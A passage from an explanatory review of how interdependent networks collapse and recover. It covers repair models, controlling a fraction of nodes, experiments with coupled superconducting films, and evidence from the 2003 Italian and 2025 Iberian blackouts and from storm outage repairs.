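Majdandzic and colleagues measure damage by p*, the fraction of nodes that have failed internally. If nodes fail at rate p and take a time τ to recover, a node is sound only if it has had no internal failure during the last τ, which has probability e^(−pτ). Hence p* = 1 − e^(−pτ). Their 2015 preprint gives p* = e^(−pτ), the fraction of sound nodes. This appears to be a misprint, and it does not affect results stated in terms of p*.

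If a is the fraction of failed nodes in A and b the fraction in B, then

1 − a = (1 − p*)(1 − r_d b)(1 − rF(a)),

where F(a) is the probability that a node has at most m active neighbours. A node is active only if it has escaped all three kinds of failure, and the equation treats them as independent. The equation for B has the same form, with a and b exchanged. If 16% of the nodes in each network have failed internally, the two equations have nine solutions, of which four are stable:

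| State | Active nodes in A | Active nodes in B |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks up | 81% | 81% |
| A up, B down | 75% | 36% |
| A down, B up | 36% | 75% |
| Both networks down | 32% | 32% |

Four states allow twelve transitions, but only ten occur. The system cannot jump directly between "A up, B down" and "A down, B up", because one network would have to recover while the other failed. The networks depend on each other, so a failure in one cannot cause the other to recover.

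As in Min and Goh's model, the system collapses and recovers at different thresholds. The equations give these values when both networks have the same internal damage:

| System | Collapses when p* rises above | Recovers when p* falls below |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 28.2% | 17.5% |
| Two networks, r_d = 0.15 | 24.1% | 9.4% |

Weak dependence lowers the collapse threshold by about four percentage points and the recovery threshold by about eight. While both networks are up, few partners have failed, so the dependency links do little harm. When both are down, about two thirds of the partners have failed, so each network hinders the other's recovery.

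Small networks can also recover without any repair. In a simulation with 100 nodes per network, chance fluctuations moved the system back and forth among all four states. *Recovery processes and dynamics in single and interdependent networks* (Majdandzic, 2016) describes such spontaneous recovery in small networks. Fluctuations become relatively smaller as a network grows, so the operator of a large system should not count on them for recovery.

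Majdandzic and colleagues' real-world example uses the prices of insurance against government default in 17 European and 8 Latin American countries from 2005 to 2014. They counted a country as active if its insurance price had risen over the previous 252 business days. Each region spent most of the time with either a high or a low share of active countries, and the two regions often switched together. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. A shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis could have moved both regions at once even if neither depended on the other, and measuring each value over a whole year makes the states look more persistent. The data also contain nothing that corresponds to a repair crew.

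### The cheapest repair

Crews can fix only internal failures, since the other two kinds disappear once a node's surroundings recover. Each repair in network A or B lowers that network's p*. On a map with the two p* values as its axes, the number of repairs is proportional to the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance moved. The plan with the fewest repairs takes the shortest route, measured this way, to the region where both networks recover.

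Suppose that both networks are down and 25% of the nodes in each have failed internally. If crews divide their work equally, they must reduce internal failures to 9.4% in each network to restore both. With 20,000 nodes in each network, this takes about 6,200 repairs. Crews can instead restore both with about 5,250 repairs by reducing internal failures to 8.3% in one network and 15.4% in the other.

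The uneven plan takes less repair because the two recoveries support each other. At 8.3%, network A can recover while B is still down. Once A is up, fewer nodes in B suffer dependency failures, so B can recover at 15.4%. These values mark a triple point on the map, where the boundary for simultaneous recovery meets the boundaries for sequential recovery. At a second triple point, the roles of A and B are swapped.

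If both networks are badly damaged, reaching either triple point takes the same amount of repair work, so crews can choose either. If only 12% of the nodes in A have failed internally, reducing internal failures to 8.3% in A and 15.4% in B takes the least work. If A is already below 8.3%, all the work should go to B.

Majdandzic and colleagues note that the order of the repairs does not change the total. But on the route with the fewest repairs, neither network recovers until crews have nearly finished in B. Network A stays down even when its internal failures have been cut to 8.3%, if B's are still at 25%. By the same equations, A would recover alone if crews first reduced its internal failures to 7.6%. The whole job would then take about 3% more repairs, which is little extra work if one network is urgently needed.

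The plan assumes that every repair costs the same, that few new failures occur while crews are at work, and that dependence is weak. Majdandzic and colleagues found that if r_d is too large, total collapse is the only stable state. With 16% internal failures, for example, the equations have no working state once r_d exceeds about 0.43. They reject such values as unrealistic because biological and man-made systems always have a working state. This argument supports assuming weak dependence in this model, but it does not measure how strongly any real networks depend on each other.

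### Restarting from a few nodes

Some networks stay down even after crews have restored every node and link. Sanhedrai and Havlin (2022), in *Sustaining a network by controlling a fraction of nodes*, studied such cases in single networks whose nodes have a level of activity instead of being simply on or off. Their main example is a set of genes that activate one another. A gene's activity decays by itself and rises with the activity of its neighbours. A neighbour with activity x contributes in proportion to x²/(1 + x²), which is close to 0 when x is small and approaches 1 when x is large.

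Let β be the strength of a link multiplied by the average number of links that a neighbour has. In a steady state,

x = βx²/(1 + x²).

One solution is x = 0, the inactive state. Any other must satisfy x + 1/x = β, which is possible only if β is at least 2. At β = 3.1, the active state is x = 2.73, and an unstable point at x = 0.37 separates it from the inactive state. The inactive state is stable at every β because, for small x, the support from neighbours is proportional to x² and is therefore smaller than the decay, which is proportional to x.

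If the network loses links until β falls below 2, it collapses. Rebuilding links until β reaches 3.1, or even 30, does not revive it. In a model of nerve cells that Sanhedrai and Havlin also studied, however, rebuilding links is sufficient once the connections are dense enough, because the network then has only an active state.

In the gene network, someone must also supply activity from outside. Suppose that an operator holds a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the nodes at a high activity. When the other nodes are nearly inactive, their activity satisfies approximately

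x = β(x² + ρ).

This quadratic has no solution if 4β²ρ exceeds 1. The inactive state then disappears and the network becomes active, so the critical fraction is about 1/(4β²). Solving for β gives 1/(2√ρ), the same expression as the recovery threshold in Min and Goh's model with scarce sources. In both models, support at low activity grows with the square of the working share.

The full equation gives the following values if operators hold nodes at an activity of 5:

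| Connectivity β after rebuilding | Share of nodes to hold active |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.6% |
| 3.1 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.26% |

Rebuilding and holding can partly replace each other. An operator who can hold only 1% of the nodes must rebuild until β is slightly above 5, while one who can hold 3% can stop rebuilding at about 3.1. When β is below 2, the network can't stay active on its own, so it would shut down again if the operator stopped holding the nodes.

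The intervention can be temporary if the goal is to restart the network. At β = 3.1, once the other nodes have passed an activity of 0.37, the network continues to the active state by itself. Sanhedrai and Havlin concentrate on permanent control, which also protects a running network by removing the inactive state that a disturbance could push it into. If operators hold more than about one ninth of the nodes at a very high activity, the abrupt transition disappears. If they hold the nodes at an activity of 1, they need to control one fifth of them.

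Sanhedrai and Havlin also cite earlier research in which holding a single node was enough. The averaged equation cannot explain this, because one node is a negligible fraction of a large network. The result depends on whether activity can spread from the node to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. If every node has four links of strength 0.7, β is 2.8 and the network can stay active once it is running, but an approximate calculation of the spread shows that one node cannot restart it, however strongly an operator drives that node. With eleven links per node, holding one node at an activity slightly above 1 is enough.

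### What the advice depends on

In all three models, it is better to act before the collapse is complete. In Di Muro and colleagues' model, repair crews can save a system during the cascade but not afterwards. Under Majdandzic and colleagues' equations, operators of two equally damaged networks must keep internal failures below 24.1% to prevent a collapse, but must reduce them to 9.4% to reverse one. Operators can also prevent an outage, rather than having to end it later, by holding enough nodes active in advance.

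In all three models, a repaired node also needs support from others. Only Di Muro and colleagues track which failed nodes border the working core, so only their model supports the advice to work outwards from it. That advice also depends on the rule that small groups cannot function. If a district has its own power plant, crews can start there as well and connect the districts later. The other two models use averages over randomly placed nodes, so they can be used to estimate how many nodes to repair or hold, but not to choose which ones.

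The advice on repair order conflicts because the models treat different obstacles to recovery. If a node fails whenever it is cut off from the core, crews must make repairs along the core's boundary. If only the number of internal failures in each network matters, the order does not affect the total. If the inactive state persists however much is rebuilt, operators must restore enough links before they can stop holding nodes active. An engineer would therefore have to find out why repaired components fail to restart before choosing a plan. Valdez and colleagues caution that such physics models show possible mechanisms and do not give precise predictions for a particular system, and that any study of real infrastructure must account for its technical details.

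None of the three models includes the effect of failures on repair. Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, argue that little evidence shows failures in one network directly causing failures in another, but that repairing a network usually requires resources from other networks. Repair crews need fuel, roads and telephones, for example. By slowing repairs, this dependence could cause a collapse without any increase in the rate of breakdowns. In the example of Majdandzic and colleagues, 16% of the nodes have failed internally when a repair takes 100 time units. If repairs took 160, the share would rise to 24.3%, just above the level at which both networks collapse.

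## Abrupt collapse and hysteresis measured in superconductors

Researchers cannot collapse and restore a power grid to measure its hysteresis. In their 2023 work on spatial cascades, Gross and colleagues say the theory had long gone untested because researchers lacked this control over infrastructure. The first laboratory test used superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, and *Nature Physics* published the paper in 2023.

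### Two films that exchange heat

The device has two films of indium oxide, each 50 nanometres thick, one above the other. The team patterned each film into a square grid of 31 by 31 stripes. A layer of aluminium oxide between the films conducts heat but not electricity.

The points where stripes cross are the nodes, and the short segments between them are the connectivity links, which carry current across the film. The material is disordered, so each segment has its own critical temperature and critical current. A segment that exceeds either limit stops superconducting and becomes an ordinary metal. It still conducts, but it now has resistance, so the current heats it. Some of this heat passes through the aluminium oxide and warms the other film, where more segments may fail. This flow of heat acts as the dependency link.

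An unbroken superconducting path across the film corresponds to the giant component. While such a path exists, the film has no resistance. Raising the temperature acts like random damage, because the segments with the lowest limits fail first, wherever they are.

The films differ from the model of Buldyrev and colleagues in that links fail instead of nodes, and a failed segment only warms its partner, which may survive. This warming effect is closer to the model of Majdandzic and colleagues, in which a failed partner makes failure more likely. The experimenter can adjust the strength of the dependency by changing the current, since the heat from a given resistance grows with the square of the current. Bonamassa and colleagues compare raising the current to raising the share of dependent nodes.

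### Smooth alone, abrupt together

The team first sent current through one film at a time while slowly warming and cooling the device. Each film's resistance rose smoothly during warming and followed the same curve back during cooling. The two films changed state at different temperatures because one was more disordered. Larger currents made the change steeper, but it remained continuous and reversible at every current tested.

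The team then sent the same currents through both films at once. Above about 15 microamperes, the films jumped together, at a higher temperature on warming than on cooling. The coupled films therefore showed abrupt collapse and hysteresis, neither of which had appeared in either film alone.

The more disordered film, which fails at a lower temperature, triggered the joint collapse, and the less disordered film led the recovery. At 24 microamperes, the collapse had a visible first stage in which the more disordered film became partly resistive below 1.7 kelvin, before the joint jump. On cooling, the pair recovered at about 1.8 kelvin.

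### How waste heat delays recovery

A simplified calculation shows where the two thresholds come from. Suppose that a film has a critical temperature T_c and that, when it is in its normal, resistive state, its own heat keeps it h degrees warmer than the chamber around it. A superconducting film produces no heat, so it survives until the chamber reaches T_c. A normal film recovers only when the chamber temperature plus h falls below T_c. Hence the film

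- collapses when the chamber warms to T_c, and
- recovers when the chamber cools to T_c − h.

The superconducting and resistive states are both stable between the temperature at which the film fails, T_c, and the lower temperature at which it recovers, T_c − h. If T_c is 2.1 kelvin and h is 0.3 kelvin, a film that failed at 2.1 kelvin stays resistive until the chamber has cooled to 1.8 kelvin. Doubling the current would make h four times as large if nothing else changed.

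In the coupled device, each film also receives heat from the other. Bonamassa and colleagues simulated the films segment by segment as they cooled. Superconducting islands multiplied, but hot segments kept them apart until the islands suddenly merged into a path across the film. An averaged version of the model predicts that at a high enough current the recovery threshold falls to absolute zero. A pair of films in the normal state would then remain in it however much the chamber cooled. The team has not observed this, and its experiments used smaller currents.

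The hysteresis has a different cause in the films than in Min and Goh's model. In the model, a collapsed node stays down because its neighbours no longer supply it, whereas in the films, failed segments keep others down by heating them. A failed power station stops supplying the servers that depend on it but does not usually damage them.

The simplified calculation gives the whole film one temperature and involves no network. Physicists had already used heat balances of this kind to explain jumps. *Quantum meets classical phase transition* (2016) attributes jumps and hysteresis in insulating indium oxide films to overheated electrons. In *The Critical Current of Disordered Superconductors near T=0* (2019), Doron, Levinson and colleagues solved a heat-balance equation to predict the currents at which superconducting films of the same material switch. They worked in strong magnetic fields,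 so their result does not directly explain the coupled films, but it does mean that a jump with hysteresis is not by itself evidence of a cascade through a network.

### Plateaus in the model and in the laboratory

A cascade should also leave a trace in time, because theory predicts a long plateau near the threshold. In the first study, the plateaus came only from the model. It calculates the current in every segment, works out the heat, updates the temperatures and repeats. With parameters fitted to the measured curves, the model collapses at 2.08 kelvin and recovers at 1.88 for a current of 24 microamperes. Close to these thresholds, the length of the plateau grows as

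(distance from the threshold)^(−ζ),

with ζ about 0.65 on warming and 0.5 on cooling. The model measures this length in rounds of calculation, not in seconds.

The agreement between model and experiment does not determine the details of the coupling. Bonamassa and colleagues changed several of the model's parameters between the preprint and the published paper, but the two thresholds stayed the same. They also obtained similar results when heat warmed the whole other film instead of only the segment directly above or below.

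Gross and colleagues measured plateaus directly in their 2024 experiment. They kept the temperature fixed, started with both films in the normal state and switched the current to just below the value at which the films recover. The resistance stayed almost constant, in some runs for thousands of seconds, and then dropped to zero. Heat passes between the films in about a millionth of a second or less, so a delay that long must involve a great many steps. The measured exponent was consistent with 1/2, as in the model's cooling runs. Small samples, which produced too little heat to couple their films strongly, changed state smoothly and without hysteresis.

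These plateaus came before a recovery. Gross and colleagues expect the same process before a collapse, but they did not measure it, so the model's exponent of 0.65 for warming remains untested.

The exponent of 1/2 is also weaker evidence for a network cascade than it may seem, because the same exponent appears near any ordinary fold, including one in the heat balance of a single object. The team estimated the branching factor by dividing each small change in resistance by the previous one. They found a ratio of 1 at the threshold, but any slow, steady drift also gives a ratio close to 1. The growth of the plateau with the cube root of the number of segments is more informative, because a heat balance for one uniform object does not include the number of segments.

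### One film is enough

If heat is the dependency link, a second film should not be necessary for an abrupt jump, because heat also spreads within a film. Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) tested this with single indium oxide networks in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*. The films changed state smoothly at low currents, but at higher currents they jumped and showed hysteresis, much as the coupled films had. A single film needed more current to jump than a coupled pair of the same size because it had fewer segments to produce heat.

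The team then made two such networks side by side, one on silicon and one on glass. At 2 kelvin, silicon conducts heat about 50,000 times as well as glass, so it carries heat away from the film much faster.

| Current through the film | Film on glass | Film on silicon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microampere | Smooth | Smooth |
| 100 microamperes | Abrupt, with hysteresis | Smooth |
| 170 microamperes | Abrupt, with hysteresis | Abrupt, with hysteresis |

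These currents cannot be compared directly with the 15 microamperes of the first experiment, because these networks were larger and the current split among more paths.

At the same current, the two films collapsed at similar temperatures, but the film on glass had to be cooled further before it recovered. The simplified calculation predicts this pattern. A superconducting film produces no heat, so the substrate hardly matters before a collapse. After a collapse, the film heats itself, and a film on glass retains more of that heat, which widens the hysteresis.

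Sallem and colleagues also found the scaling characteristic of a mixed-order transition. As a resistive film cooled towards its recovery threshold, the difference between its resistance and the value at the jump shrank in proportion to the square root of the remaining temperature difference. This scaling appeared on the failed side of the transition in the films, whose segments can recover as well as fail, but on the working side in the percolation models.

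The team mapped the current with a magnetic sensor, using a niobium network because it gives a stronger signal. At 0.1 milliamperes, a complex pattern of current paths formed gradually as the network cooled. At 1 milliampere, the maps switched directly from the normal pattern to the superconducting one.

These results agree with Bashan and Havlin's finding that dependency links can cause a jump within a single network. They also change the interpretation of the first experiment, because sending current through both films added a second source of heat as well as a second network, and the extra heat alone can produce a jump.

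### When heat spreads further

In the lattice models, a dependency link has the same strength at any length. Heat weakens as it spreads. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, studied the consequences in simulations of grids with 100 segments on each side. If r is the distance that heat typically travels, measured in segments, the share of a segment's heat that remains at its source is about

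1/(4πr²).

This is 8% for r = 1 and 0.08% for r = 10. Increasing the range therefore also weakens the effect on any one neighbour.

As r increased, the simulated transition changed from continuous to a spreading patch and then to a mixed-order jump, as in the lattice models. Long links weaken the lattice models but had the opposite effect here. When Yadid and colleagues warmed two coupled films, the pair stayed superconducting up to a higher temperature if heat spread across the whole grid than if it stayed where it was produced.

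The explanation involves a third kind of interaction, in which a segment that becomes resistive sheds some of its current to neighbouring segments and brings them closer to failure. Heat that stays nearby warms those neighbours and keeps the failed segment in its normal state. Heat that spreads widely warms every segment slightly and does little extra harm to those already carrying extra current. Yadid and colleagues call the stabilization modest and describe it as an "existence result" for one set-up, not a general rule.

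In example runs that cooled two coupled films, the pair recovered at 1.40 kelvin when heat had a short range (r = 1) but only at 1.32 kelvin when it had a long range (r = 100). Single films recovered at the highest temperature when r was about 1.7. A segment that becomes superconducting stops producing heat, which cools its neighbours and helps them recover. At intermediate range, this cooling is still concentrated enough for a superconducting patch to grow, first across the direction of the current and then along it. The dependency that spreads failure during warming therefore also spreads recovery during cooling, which the standard cascade model does not allow.

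The simulations also produced hysteresis without a jump in a single film with short-range heat. The film changed state continuously in both directions, but the warming and cooling curves did not coincide. The lattices of Choi and colleagues behaved similarly, although the gap between their curves came from the need for two resources. In the films, the gap arises because a film that starts in the normal state is already heating itself.

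### From heat to infrastructure

The experiments show that a dependency between parts can make a smooth, reversible change abrupt and hysteretic in a real material. They do not show how much repair a damaged grid would need. When the chamber cools, every segment regains its superconductivity without anyone having to reach it, replace it or decide which segment comes first. The gap between collapse and recovery is measured in temperature or current, and no known rule converts it into a number of power lines.

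The power supply also drives a fixed current through the films, and the films cannot reduce it themselves. An experimenter can lower the current, much as grid operators disconnect customers to reduce the load. Gross and colleagues found that, at a fixed temperature, the films recover once the current is low enough and then remain superconducting as it rises again, up to the higher collapse threshold. Temporarily lowering the current can therefore restore superconductivity without further cooling.

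In the conference poster *Mixed-order phase transitions driven by two types of interactions*, Sallem, Wang and colleagues suggest that modelling infrastructure as a system with two interactions could help prevent catastrophic failures. That would work only if failures in infrastructure feed back on one another as strongly as heat does in the films, and only data from infrastructure can show whether they do.

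## What power grids show

The 2003 Italian blackout inspired Buldyrev and colleagues' model, so it is a natural test of whether grids collapse as the theory describes. The restarts after that blackout and the 2025 Iberian blackout provide evidence on the second claim, that recovery is costly.

### How Italy lost its power

Early on 28 September 2003, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, mostly through the Alps. The official account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

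At 03:01, the heavily loaded Lukmanier line in Switzerland heated up and sagged towards a tree. Current jumped to the tree, and the line disconnected. Operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked them because the alternating voltages at the line's two ends were too far out of step.

The power shifted to other lines. The nearby San Bernardino line now carried about 110% of its nominal capacity, which it could withstand for about 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. The cut took another ten minutes and was too small. Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water into reservoirs, and its operators could have stopped the pumps within about five minutes. Swiss operators were supposed to request this under their checklist for the emergency.

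At 03:25, the San Bernardino line also sagged, sparked over to a tree and disconnected. This left the remaining lines into Italy heavily overloaded, and they disconnected within about 12 seconds.

Italy was suddenly short of about 6,600 MW. Automatic relays disconnected pumps and customers using 10,900 MW, which would have more than covered the shortfall. But the voltage in northern Italy had dropped sharply just before the separation, and power plants supplying another 7,500 MW shut down. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls. It dropped from 50 hertz to 47.5, the level at which the remaining plants disconnect to prevent damage. The whole system, except for one small area in the south, collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

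Separation alone does not explain the collapse. In May 1993, most of the Italian grid also broke away from the rest of Europe, leaving it 4,100 MW short. Voltages stayed stable, the relays restored the balance, and it kept running at about 48.8 hertz. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, the separated grid would have failed.

### How much of the failure ran through the communication network

Percolation researchers describe the 2003 blackout differently. Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev and Havlin, write that the power failure damaged communication and transport networks, and that the failure of those networks then accelerated the grid's failure. Danziger and Barabási note that researchers often use the blackout to illustrate such a cascade, and cite a 2008 paper by Rosato and colleagues and the 2010 paper by Buldyrev and colleagues as examples.

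The official investigation does not support this account of the collapse. UCTE identified four root causes: the failed attempt to reconnect the first line, the operators' lack of urgency about the second, the instability of the Italian grid during the separation, and possibly inadequate tree cutting. None of these is a communication network failure. The telephone worked, although the Swiss and Italian operators disagree about whether the Swiss caller mentioned the lost line.

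Communication networks also had little role in the last two and a half minutes, because the relays that disconnect customers respond to the frequency they measure locally. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that such controls do not depend on communication.

Communication failures affected the restoration. At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, the control centre in Rome lost its data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome because a telecommunications network had failed. The data returned at 13:17. At 08:50, the centre also lost data from the areas around Naples and Palermo for several hours. Remote switching failed at some substations, and crews had to travel there to operate the equipment by hand.

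Sources differ on how much the data losses delayed restoration. UCTE judged that the first had little effect on the restoration time, but that the second further complicated work in the centre and south. In the preprint of their paper, Danziger and Barabási give communication failures a larger role and conclude that these failures prolonged the recovery but did not cause a cascade in the grid. Korkali and colleagues also distinguish between prolonging a blackout and widening it.

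The Italian blackout is therefore good evidence that a power grid can collapse abruptly, but it does not show that dependence between two networks caused the collapse.

### Why overloads can jump over distance

Power engineers object more generally to percolation models. Physical laws determine how much power each line carries, and those flows can make a grid fail while it is still connected.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 MW between two regions, 300 MW each, and each has a capacity of 400 MW. If one fails, the other two must carry 450 MW each, so they overload and disconnect as well. A percolation model would not predict this, because two intact lines still connect the regions after the first failure. If each line had a capacity of 500 MW, the other two would stay connected.

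The three lines may also be far apart. Power spreads over all parallel routes, so the next line to fail need not be near the last one. Korkali and colleagues report that many successive failures in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. The lattice models represent distance by the length of dependency links, which stays fixed, but in a power grid the lines that endanger one another change with every failure and with the pattern of supply and demand.

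Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They used data from 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes, and removed up to ten nodes from each. For every case they calculated two quantities:

- Connectivity loss: the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach along working lines.
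- Blackout size: the demand that goes unserved after a simulated cascade of overloads, with power flows recalculated after each failure.

Averaged over many simulations, connectivity loss and blackout size both showed that the grids were more vulnerable to targeted attacks than to random failures. The two measures agreed poorly in individual cases. Their correlation was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures, where connectivity loss accounted for about 4% of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% led to very large blackouts. Connectivity loss gave only a rough lower bound on blackout size.

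The choice of measure also affected which nodes appeared most important to protect. These were the nodes with the most links when measured by connectivity loss, but the nodes carrying the most power in the cascade simulation. Removing ten of the high-power nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes.

The study compares one model with another, not with actual blackouts. It uses simplified power-flow equations and covers only single grids. Even so, the number of connected nodes is a poor guide to what a particular failure will do to a grid, and coupling a second network to that grid would not remove the problem.

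### When sharing load makes grids safer

Connections between grids can both spread and relieve overloads. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) looked for the number of connections that best balances the two effects.

In a sandpile model, grains of sand represent load and land on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours. A few grains disappear on the way, so sand does not accumulate without limit.

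A grain that arrives at a node with k links topples it with a probability of about 1/k, and a node that topples sends out k grains. Each moving grain therefore sets one more in motion on average. This branching factor of 1 also occurs at the threshold of a percolation cascade with unlimited dependency length. Most sandpile cascades are small, but a few involve almost the whole network.

The main simulations used two random networks with 2,000 nodes each, in which every node had three links. In each network, a share p of the nodes also had a link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to 0.075, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by about 70%. As p rose further, the chance increased again.

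The branching factor explains the initial decline. By Brummitt and colleagues' formulas, when p is 0.075, each toppled node causes an average of 0.981 more to topple in its own network and 0.019 in the other. Local cascades die out slightly sooner, and the other network usually absorbs the load it receives. With too many links, diverted load returns more often. Every new link also increases the load the system can hold, so more load is available to spread in a large cascade.

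The team also simulated two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. The largest cascades in one of the grids became smaller as the number of connecting lines rose from zero to eight to sixteen.

The best value of p depends on which network's risk one wants to reduce. If each node has three links in one network and four in the other, the first network is safest at about p = 0.05 and the second at about p = 0.3. For the two networks as a whole, the largest cascades grow with every added link between them. Small cascades are least common when the networks are separate.

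The links between the networks carry load and no node needs a partner to work, so these results do not contradict the theory of mutual collapse. The links are closer to the cross-links of Hu and colleagues, which let passengers switch between trains and planes, than to dependency links. The sandpile model also shares a weakness with percolation, because sand moves only to neighbouring nodes, while electricity redistributes over the whole grid.

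### When communication helps to stop a cascade

Korkali and colleagues studied the coupling between a power grid and its communication network, which was the subject of the original theory. Their main point is that communication is useful, because a control centre that knows a line is overloaded can reduce demand or generation elsewhere before the line fails. The standard cascade model omits this benefit, though it includes the harm that a failed communication node can do.

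The preprint *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. The communication network was a copy of the grid with 10% of its link ends moved at random. A share q of the power nodes were connected to the communication network. After each minute of simulated time, the control centre collected data from every node it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads.

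How failures pass between the networks varies from place to place, so the team tested three versions:

| Version | When a power node loses supply | When a communication node fails | Effect of increasing q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Its communication node keeps working | Does not occur | The grid becomes more robust |
| Intermediate | Its communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | The control centre can no longer monitor or adjust the power node | The grid becomes more robust, but less so than in the ideal version |
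| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate version | The power node also fails at once | The grid becomes less robust |

In the percolation model of the same networks, robustness fell as q rose, whatever the size of the initial failure. The intermediate version gave the opposite result for the Polish grid and for four artificial networks of the same size.

The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether a power node fails as soon as it loses communication. Korkali and colleagues consider such immediate failure unrealistic. Grid operators generally use their own communication networks instead of the public internet, and almost all the communication nodes have batteries. When a communication node fails, operators lose control of that location, but electricity still flows there.

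Batteries eventually run down, however, and each simulation covered at most 30 minutes. The control centre in Rome lost its data three hours after the collapse. The simulations support closer coupling as a way to stop a cascade, but they do not cover a restart that takes most of a day.

They also leave open how abrupt the collapse is. For single grids, Korkali and colleagues report in the preprint that the chance of keeping more than half of the network connected fell more gradually in the power-flow model than in a simple model of contagion. There could still be a jump, because averaging over many simulations can hide one.

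### The reply from percolation research

Valdez and colleagues accept that their models are simplified, but argue that a realistic model of infrastructure has so many parameters that it is very hard to tell which mechanism produces a result.

They also argue that overloads and dependency links have much in common. If node A fails because it has to take over node B's load, then A depended on B, even though no diagram of the grid would show a link between them. On this view, the engineers are disputing how to draw the dependency links, not whether they exist.

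Valdez and colleagues themselves note a limit to the analogy. The final state of a percolation cascade depends only on the network and the initial failures, whereas the final state of an overload cascade also depends on the order in which lines fail. Whether collapse looks abrupt can therefore depend on how a model times the removal of overloaded lines. Some power-flow models remove one overloaded line at a time and recalculate the flows after each removal. Their blackouts vary widely in size, and large ones are less common than small ones, in line with historical records. Other models remove all overloaded lines at once, and their blackouts are usually either small or enormous.

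Spare capacity also affects how a network collapses. In an overload model that Valdez and colleagues review, each node can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin. When many nodes fail at the start, the collapse is abrupt if the margin is small and continuous if it is large. This model has only one network, so an abrupt collapse in a grid is not by itself evidence of interdependence.

### Black start

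Restarting a grid is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start. A steam plant has to run the pumps that feed its boiler, and many generators draw the current for their electromagnets from the grid. After a total blackout, this supply is gone. Engineers call a restart from plants that can start by themselves, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines, a black start. These plants correspond to the source nodes in Min and Goh's model.

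Operators begin by opening the switches that connect the dead grid, so that a starting plant does not have to supply everything at once. They start one plant and energise a line to a larger plant nearby, which can then run its pumps. Next they reconnect customers in small steps, keeping demand equal to supply. This forms an island, a small grid that runs alone. Once several islands are stable, operators match their frequencies and voltages and join them.

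Italy's plan for restoring power in 2003 used 24 self-starting units and 26 routes. It also relied on plants that had disconnected from the grid but kept running to supply their own equipment. Of the 31 large units that attempted this, only eight succeeded. UCTE concluded that the blackout might have been shorter if more units had kept running or had been able to start by themselves.

Much of the help in restoring power came from abroad. The first line to Switzerland was back in service at 03:46, 18 minutes after the collapse, and operators extended the supply from north to south. Half of the load was back after six and a half hours and 99% after fifteen. Several attempts to restart Sicily on its own failed, so operators supplied it from the mainland, at first with no more than 200 MW. Sicily was the last region to recover, and full supply returned at 21:40.

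The Italian restart also faced limits that Min and Goh's model leaves out. The blackout had interrupted the nightly refilling of reservoirs, so the hydroelectric plants that supported the restart began to run short of water. Some long lines stayed off because energising them with too little load attached would have pushed the voltage too high.

A blackout that began shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025 forced Spain and Portugal to carry out a black start. ENTSO-E (2026), the successor to UCTE, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. It does not list a communication failure. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026), the official panel called it the first blackout caused by excessive voltage. Percolation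 models do not include voltage, which had fallen too low in the Italian blackout.

Hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped restore the supply, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a page from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first black-start attempts failed, but eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, roughly 12 and 15 hours after the collapse. Digital Substation, a trade publication, calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to equipment that regulates voltage or protects the grid.

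### Repairs that need other networks

Most power cuts are local and need no black start. If a storm brings down a line, every home it supplies gets power again when a crew repairs it. Danziger and Barabási studied how quickly this happens, using US utilities' live outage maps to record the place, time and duration of more than five million outages in 2019.

If crews always repair the same share of open outages per hour, twice as many outages should lead to twice as many repairs. For most utilities, this was true 95% of the time. During large disruptions, crews made fewer repairs than expected, and the 30 utilities with the most outages showed a similar pattern.

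A shortage of crews could explain this, but Danziger and Barabási point to recovery coupling, their term for the way repairs to one network depend on other networks. A severe storm damages roads and telephone networks along with the power lines. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, other researchers documented at least 85 cases in which the recovery of one system depended on another. Some flooded roads had drainage pumps that needed electricity, and the crews who could have restored it needed the roads.

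The pair tested the two explanations using outages during Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded parts of the Houston area in September 2019. A shortage of crews should slow repairs throughout a utility's area, whereas blocked roads should slow them only nearby. More than 95% of the outages over 30 kilometres from a flooded road ended within ten hours, but 40% of those within 5 kilometres lasted longer than that. Outages far from flooded roads ended as quickly as outages did when there was no storm.

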